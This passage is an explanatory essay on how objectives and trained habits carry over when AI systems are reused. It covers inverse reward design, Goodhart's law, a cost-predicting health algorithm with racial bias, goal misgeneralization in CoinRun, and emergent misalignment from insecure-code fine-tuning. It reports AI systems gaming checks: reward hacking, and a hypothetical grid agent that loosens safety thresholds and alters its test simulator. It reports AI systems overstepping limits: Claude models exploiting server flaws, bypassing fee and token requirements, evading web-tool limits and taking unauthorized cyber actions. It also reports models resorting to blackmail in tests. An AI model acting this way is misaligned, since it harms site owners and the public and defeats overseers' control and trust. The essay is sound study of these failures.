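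Designers may not notice that they have done this. People often choose something for its effects rather than for its own sake, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning goals from people's choices can confuse these two motives.

### Treating the objective as a clue

A machine could allow for the fact that its objective was meant for somewhere else. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to do this with a reward function, the numerical score that developers train an AI system to increase. Their method treats the written reward function as a clue to what the designer wanted in the training setting. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behavior there, judged by their true goal. In symbols,

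*P*(written | true goal, training setting) ∝ *e*<sup>β*V*</sup>,

where *V* is how much the behavior that results from the written function is worth by the true goal, in the training setting. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures the designer's skill. If β is 0, the designer picks a function at random, and if it is large, the designer almost always picks the best one. The machine then works backward with Bayes' rule, as search planners do when they update a map:

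*P*(true goal | written, training setting) ∝ *P*(written | true goal, training setting) × *P*(true goal).

In the hospital example, suppose the true goal is equally likely to be *a* or *a* + 2*b*, the designer could have written either one, and β is 0.3. The designer wrote *a*.

| Setting the designer had in mind | Chance of writing *a* if the goal is *a* | Chance of writing *a* if the goal is *a* + 2*b* | Resulting probability that the goal is *a* |
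|---|---|---|---|
| Hillview | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lakeside | 95% | 5% | 95% |

Both functions lead to the same schedule at Hillview, so the designer's choice between them is no evidence of whether the calls matter. The same function written for Lakeside would be strong evidence that they don't.

A machine that arrives at Lakeside from Hillview should therefore treat its goal as uncertain, and it needs a way to plan under that uncertainty. In the version that worked best for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine compares each plan with what it achieved in training and picks the plan that does best in its worst case. Training achieved 10 if the goal is *a*, and 20 if it is *a* + 2*b*. Five hours of each job would fall 5 short under either goal, while 10 hours of treatment would fall 10 short if the goal is *a* + 2*b*. The machine therefore splits its time, which is worth 15 by the true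 goal, compared with 10 for following the literal goal.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target while staying off the grass. The designer had thought only of dirt, grass and targets, but about 5 percent of the squares on the test maps were lava. A robot that took the reward function literally might drive straight through the lava. The robot using inverse reward design could work out that any penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior in training, so it went around. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square, though it did worse when software had first sorted every square into one of the familiar types.

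A robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as a pot of gold. The method also takes a lot of computation, because to judge one possible goal, the machine has to work out how it would have behaved under many other reward functions, and each of these is a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations and considered only goals that are weighted sums of known features. The method can't find the true goal if it isn't close to one of the candidates.

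The machine also needs information about the setting the designer had in mind. This is probably the easiest requirement to meet, and people could benefit from that information without any of the mathematics. If RAND's siting model had come with a note that it suited cities where fire companies are usually in their firehouses, New York's planners would have had a good reason to recheck it for the South Bronx.

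### Watching an expert in more than one place

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's goal from their behavior, has the same weakness if all the examples come from one setting. *GIFT* (2026) notes that a robot's learned reward function may explain its training examples but still respond unpredictably to objects not in them.

Examples from a second setting can help. An expert's examples at Hillview show how strongly they prefer more treatment to less, but not how much they value calls. The same expert's examples at Lakeside show how much more they value calls than treatment. Together, the two sets of examples give both weights. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work had established that as few as two sufficiently different settings can be enough. Their method chooses the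 settings where an expert's demonstrations would be most informative. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable goal.

The guarantees assume that the expert acts almost optimally, with a known amount of randomness, and that the goal is a weighted sum of known features. Some error may remain in settings unlike any of those available, however many demonstrations the expert gives. Most importantly, the guarantees assume that the expert has the same goal in every setting. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes this assumption. It is reasonable for a robot that has to carry the same cup across a different floor. But a county that reuses a measles planner to schedule flu shots has changed the goal, and more measles demonstrations won't show how valuable a flu shot is.

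### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Hitch had given a similar warning about criteria two decades earlier, though only in words. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it becomes a target.

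| Kind | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks luck and error | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Extreme scores lie where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal | Building so many windmills that they slow the wind |
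| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | Breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones (a story that may not be true) |

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the basketball example, describes regressional errors as the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for them. If a score is the sum of true ability and an independent error that varies just as much, a player who scores 10 points above average has, on average, a true ability 5 points above average. Choosing players by score still helps, but the expected gain in ability is smaller than the difference in scores.

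Causal errors are harder to spot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose informative answers may tend to be both longer and better. A learned reward function may therefore come to favor length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. The feedback loop in crime forecasting is another causal error.

Goodhart's law concerns the harm from optimizing a measure too hard, but moving an objective to a new setting can do harm without any stronger optimization. At Lakeside, moving a single hour from calls to treatment makes things worse, so even a weak optimizer does damage, while at Hillview the most powerful optimizer possible would do none. In the content service, by contrast, the setting stays the same and the harm comes from optimizing too far. The two sources of harm overlap in extremal errors, where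 strong optimization can carry a system into conditions that nobody has examined, much as a transfer does.

Because of this difference, a small trial would expose the fault at Lakeside if someone measured the true value, but a small trial of the content service would look like a success because the early changes really are improvements. Someone who reuses an old tool and also makes it more powerful needs to test it in the new setting and keep checking it as the optimization gets stronger.

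How much harm strong optimization does depends partly on how often the measure is wildly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) explain that pushing a measure further can be useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form), depending on how common very large errors are. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend this to errors that are related to the goal. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for a higher score keeps improving the goal. In another example, large errors are fairly common and tend to occur when the goal is low. With one choice of numbers, the goal averages 1 overall but only about 0.001 among options that score above 30, because nearly all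 of those scores come from errors.

These results would be more useful if people knew in advance what the errors looked like. An organization may have years of error data from the source setting, but it can learn little from them about how large the errors can get in the target setting.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Another possible answer is to write a better objective, one that is safe everywhere. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes this would take. They consider a very capable system that knows its environment and pursues a fixed objective about outcomes. To keep the results acceptable, the objective must contain at least

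*K*/*p* bits.

*K* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that the system could bring it about, and *p* is the highest of these chances. The division by *p* is the part that matters for transfers, because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible where the system ends up, so the objective has to cover roughly 1/*p* alternatives.

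One hypothetical example is an AI system that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective measures the number of outages and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every such trick beforehand.

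Marklund and colleagues conclude that the information required would be prohibitive, but this depends heavily on the numbers. If the acceptable level is 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary objective gives about 0.001, and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. They reach an impossible amount by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, whereas people generalize all the time. They relax this assumption only by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalization within a group and none between groups. The result is more convincing as an explanation of why the task gets harder as the number of possible settings grows than as a prediction of catastrophe.

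A crude objective can still be useful. Under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimization does better than acting with no information, a result called "Goldilocks' Law". But the right amount depends on the setting, so a limit that worked in one setting may allow too much optimization in another.

### The portability trap

All these models assume a correct description of the new setting. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) focus more on the social conditions that such a description tends to leave out. They define the portability trap as the failure to understand that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. They argue that programmers are especially prone to it because their training teaches them to admire code that works anywhere. To a programmer, predicting who will default on a loan, commit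 another crime or be a bad employee can look like the same classification task.

Mistakes have very different consequences in hiring and in court. If software that screens job applications lets through a weak candidate, the employer wastes an interview. If similar software wrongly labels a defendant as dangerous, that person may stay in jail. A balance between false positives and false negatives that suits hiring could be indefensible when deciding whom to jail. The same problem exists within one field, because two courts may have different concerns about fairness, or their judges may respond differently to the same score.

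Machine learning has methods for adapting a model to new data, but Selbst and colleagues consider them too limited because these methods represent a new context only as a change in the statistics of inputs and outcomes. Such a method might adjust Hillview's tool for Lakeside's older patients without accounting for the fact that nobody at Lakeside makes the calls.

In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) count portability among the risks of using one machine-learning architecture for almost everything. The success of linear programming in refineries suggests that reusing a general technique is less dangerous than reusing a finished system without reexamining its objective or definition of fairness. Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often transfers fail.

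### Measuring whether behavior carries over

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measure something close to this in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They had language models play seven games from experimental economics, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing between lotteries. Each game came in 40 versions with different stories but the same rules and payoffs. If only the payoffs matter, a formula that predicts a model's choices in some versions should work equally well in the others.

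To test this, they fitted one formula to a set of source versions and another to the target version, and compared the two on new choices from the target. Their measure is the largest average difference that could appear between the two formulas under any scoring rule with values from 0 to 1. It runs from 0, when the formulas give identical results, to 1.

| Game | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.052 |
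| Guessing what others will guess | about 0.20 |
| Two-player games with a payoff table | about 0.20 |
| Contributing to a public good | 0.464 |
| Offering a split that the other player can reject | 0.480 |
| Giving money away | 0.525 |
| Trusting a partner with money | 0.525 |

The gap averaged 0.349 overall. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average from 0.373 to 0.326. Reasoning cut the gap by about 80 percent in the games with a payoff table but increased it by 21 percent in the game where a player can reject an offer. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, came close to the best results in the three games it played.

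The four main models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of Llama 3.1) are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not describe current systems. The measure also does not account for how far apart two predictions are, so many small shifts can add up to a large gap. Whether the stories are irrelevant depends on who is judging the model, since someone might reasonably want it to be more generous to a colleague than to an anonymous player, even when the payoffs are the same.

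Dong and colleagues prove that, if there is only one best way to behave, a model that always does what the evaluator wants must behave the same way in every version. But a model can behave the same way in every version without doing what the evaluator wants. The scheduling tool chooses 10 hours of treatment at both Hillview and Lakeside, and at Lakeside it loses half the possible value. Testing for consistent behavior can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Experiments on trained models have to examine the goal a system pursues as well as how consistently it behaves.

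### Whose goal the theory recovers

Nearly all of this mathematics assumes a single true goal. Inverse reward design tries to infer the designer's goal, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the expert's. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) identifies combining the preferences of several affected people as a separate alignment problem, and the results above do not solve it.

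Suppose Lakeside's managers value treatment more because it brings in money, so their goal is 2*a* + *b*, while the patients' goal is *a* + 2*b*. The managers' best schedule is all treatment, and the patients' is all calls. Observing the managers in a hundred hospitals would reveal their goal very precisely, but it wouldn't show that their goal should take priority over the patients' goal. Five hours of each would give both sides 15 out of a possible 20, but choosing that schedule means deciding that the two sides count equally.

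Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* that defining acceptable performance for an AI system gives power to whoever does it. Selbst and colleagues add that ideas such as fairness are politically contested and change over time, so fixing one definition in code means taking a side. A perfect method for inferring goals could have let New York choose which fire companies to close exactly according to the mayor's priorities, but residents of the South Bronx would still have had to go to court to argue for their own.

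## What AI models carry from training into new uses

Developers write down part of what an AI system aims for, such as predicting next year's medical bills, and anyone who reuses the system can ask about that objective and change it. The system may also have acquired habits in training that nobody wrote down. These are harder to find and can cause trouble in a new use even if the written objective was right.

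### Predicting bills to find the sick

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and doctors' appointments. Because these programs are expensive, they use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had rare access to a widely used tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

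A study compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients whose software scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to be selected automatically. The software did not use race as an input.

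The cause was the software's objective, which was to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poor patients have more trouble getting to a doctor and partly because of distrust and discrimination. Because the scores tracked spending, they understated how sick Black patients were compared with white patients.

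This is less clearly a transfer than the county's reuse of a measles planner, because the manufacturer sold the software for choosing patients. But the software's objective fits budgeting better than care. The manufacturer had some reason to choose that objective, since the programs were partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading tools by how well they predicted costs. Federal health analysts made a similar choice in 1966 when they valued lives by lost earnings. In both cases, the dollar figures already existed, and health was much harder to measure.

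Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new versions, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each version put in the top 3 percent.

| Quantity predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
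| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The proportion of Black patients nearly doubled, but all three versions predicted reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem.

The study's best-known figure is larger and comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Real software would probably achieve less, because it has to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used the illnesses they turned out to have.

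Doctors had the final say over most enrollments but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed only what the software predicted, to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. The study did not test the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the extra care, but it shows that a new objective can greatly reduce a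 disparity once someone has identified the old one.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Changing the objective doesn't help if the objective was already correct. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The agent got 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else.

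In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, just as two different goals produced the same schedule at Hillview hospital.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, they require that the agent earns little reward and that, on average,

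*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ).

Here τ is the path the agent took. The left side is the probability that a system with some goal would take that path, and the right side is the probability for a system without one. Bayes' rule then gives the likely goal. Suppose an agent seeking the coin would run past it in 5 percent of levels, and an agent seeking the right-hand wall would do so in 90 percent. Someone who starts by considering these two goals equally likely and sees the agent run past the coin twice should be 99.7 percent sure that it is seeking the wall.

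A score alone can fail to show that an agent learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59 percent of levels after the researchers moved it, but a simple baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, because an agent can run into a coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

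Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of error in other games. One agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It had trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned it nothing. Another agent had learned to find a yellow line, and nothing in its training distinguished color from shape as the goal. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

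These agents were small networks that each learned one game from pixels, and nobody could explain the game to them. The experiments prove that an agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, but they can't show how often this happens in today's language models.

### Bad habits that spread from code

Companies often adapt a language model to a job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. When asked about other subjects, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

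According to the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for teaching. The teaching examples contained the same flawed code, so the models had apparently learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

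Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the original GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time when the prompt resembled a programming task. They then examined three remedies that had seemed to work, asking the same open-ended questions with and without a cue from the training data. For the first two rows of the table, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python. For the third, it was a statement that the answer was for a class.

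| Remedy | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary helpful chat (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 helpful chats afterward (GPT-4o) | Almost none | 0.41% |
| Saying that the insecure code is for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Almost none | 7.1% |

The cue can be ordinary. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

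Moving a model to a new use could supply such a cue. If a company tests a chatbot on customers' questions and then uses it to write software, the new job may resemble the bad training examples in a way the old one did not. The earlier tests would not have revealed the problem.

However, the researchers deliberately put harmful examples in the training data, and their experiments were small and used models that are old by late 2026. The effect also varied a good deal. GPT-4o trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time when given the classroom cue.

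### Learning to cheat

A November 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer to how companies train AI systems. It examined reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward function without doing what the function is meant to measure. For instance, a model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might tamper with the tests.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a study in which models that had learned to reward hack on coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere. The researchers then gave the models safety training based on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task by taking actions.

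The researchers tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt told the model that reward hacking was allowed. This reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in later tests without that prompt. The researchers suggest that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks the association. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

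Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave behind unwanted behavior that certain prompts bring back. In one experiment, they used training data that had led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time, and added the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example. Seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in no more than 1 percent of answers without the prompt, but did so almost every time when it was restored. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

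The weakness was smaller under conditions more like Anthropic's. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the repeated training prompt 11.6 percent of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Anthropic's result may therefore hold up better than the Hitler experiment suggests. But the figure of 75 to 90 percent comes from tests without the training prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen if a later user wrote a similar prompt.

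### What leading models did in 2026

In experiments, researchers control the training, so they can show that it causes a habit. Observations from real use are more relevant to people who want to reuse a model, but they are weaker evidence of what caused a habit.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the models by the standards it applies to people. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

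The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models had met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

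Relying on a first attempt could be a habit from training on short tasks with automatic grading, where revising a good enough answer doesn't raise the score. But the models may also have lacked the ability to do better, or not known what Epoch's editors like. Epoch compared finished products rather than versions of one model trained differently, so its results don't show which of these explanations is right. They show that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in a particular job.

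Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a requirement for a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

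In these cases, the system seems to have learned to finish its task whatever is in the way. Anthropic had suggested something similar about four more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems or took other unauthorized actions online. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The people who set up the tests were partly at fault. They had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards. In three of the incidents, a misconfigured test environment accidentally gave the models internet access, and in the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 access on purpose. Anthropic says its research into how such misalignment arises is at an early stage.

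Neither Epoch's results nor Anthropic's cases show that training caused the behavior. To show that, a developer would have to train two versions of a model, changing only the suspected part of the training, and give both the same tasks.

### Telling a model about its new job

People can tell a language model what its new job is, which is a great advantage over the tools of the 1960s and 1970s. New York's planners could not tell RAND's siting model that many fire companies in the South Bronx were usually out on calls. Somebody had to rewrite the program or use a different one. If the county that took over the measles planner had been using a language model, an employee could have typed that the shots were now for flu and that another town's promise no longer applied. Several of the historical mistakes would have been easy to correct this way, if someone had noticed them.

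Instructions don't always overcome a habit, though. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had edited the transcript of one cybersecurity incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and still took offensive actions. This was one transcript, from a test in which people had told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Dubiński and colleagues' experiment shows that an instruction can even have the opposite effect, since telling a model never to adopt an unexpected character could prompt it to adopt one.

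Learned habits are also harder to inspect than written assumptions, such as the one General Kenney's staff found in RAND's bomber study, that there would be a single strike. Someone who read the CoinRun agent's reward function would have wrongly concluded that the agent was after the coin. People mostly have to find such habits by watching what a system does.

An AI model's behavior is easy to test repeatedly. Dubiński and colleagues could ask a model the same question 100 times, while a fire department can't close a firehouse 100 times to measure the effect on fire damage. But 100 tries may not be enough to detect rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in 0.41 percent of answers, as in their second remedy, 100 tries will miss the problem about two times out of three. A tester needs about 730 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and even then the prompts must contain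 the right cue.

AI agents also differ from older tools because they can act before a person reviews their output. Fire chiefs had days or weeks to reject recommendations from RAND's models, but an AI agent can submit a form on a government website before anyone has read it.

### Good habits spread too

The same experiments also show that a little variety in training can teach an agent a goal that holds well beyond the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of those levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. How much variety is enough depends on the task. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread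 the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's position.

An agent can also improve after moving to a new setting. In the 2023 CoinRun study, a second agent kept learning in levels with the coin in new places, without any information about rewards. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

Training language models on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Even with the programming cue, the misalignment rate was only 0.41 percent. Good behavior spread from those conversations to questions on other subjects, though not perfectly.

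Anthropic's experience with blackmail is harder to interpret. In earlier tests, its researchers put leading models in invented situations, and some resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's alignment blog now refers to substantial progress in those tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traces the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says it has completely removed the behavior from newer models. If so, the behavior came from general training text, not from training for a particular job, and later training could undo it. But Anthropic is describing its own models on tests it knows well, and its 2025 study had shown that a model can pass chat-like tests and still keep much of its misalignment in agentic work.

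### Checks before reuse

Someone who wants to use an AI system for a new purpose can make several checks, some of which European law will eventually require for high-risk uses.

- **Find out what the system predicts or maximizes, and compare that with the real need in each group of people it will affect.** The hospital software predicted costs accurately for Black and white patients, and only a comparison with their illnesses revealed the bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes this question. The check doesn't have to be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three candidate quantities on a balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data.
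- **Separate things that always went together in the old setting.** Moving the coin exposed a fault that no number of ordinary levels could have shown. The result also needs a baseline that ignores the goal, because 59 percent looks good until someone compares it with 55.5.
- **Test the system on the actual job.** Chat-like tests missed misalignment that appeared in agentic work, and models with nearly equal benchmark scores were 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks.
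- **Ask the developer what the fine-tuning data and training prompts looked like, and put similar features in the tests.** A request for Python text or a mention of fishing was enough to bring out hidden misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess such cues, so a developer's refusal to answer is a reason for caution.
- **Keep the facts the same and change how they are presented.** Dong and colleagues, who found that models often play the same game differently when its story changes, give the example of a loan application. A bank could keep the applicant's income, debts and credit history fixed, rewrite the life story and see whether the recommendation changes.
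- **Limit what the system is able to do, as well as telling it what not to do.** Claude found ways around restrictions on real websites, and a clearer warning that its surroundings were real did not stop Claude Mythos 5. An agent that has no access to a live website can't submit a form there.
- **Measure how much human reviewers correct.** The hospital's doctors could overrule the software, but the patients they enrolled were hardly different from a random choice among people with similar scores. Any organization that keeps its reviewers' decisions can make the same comparison.
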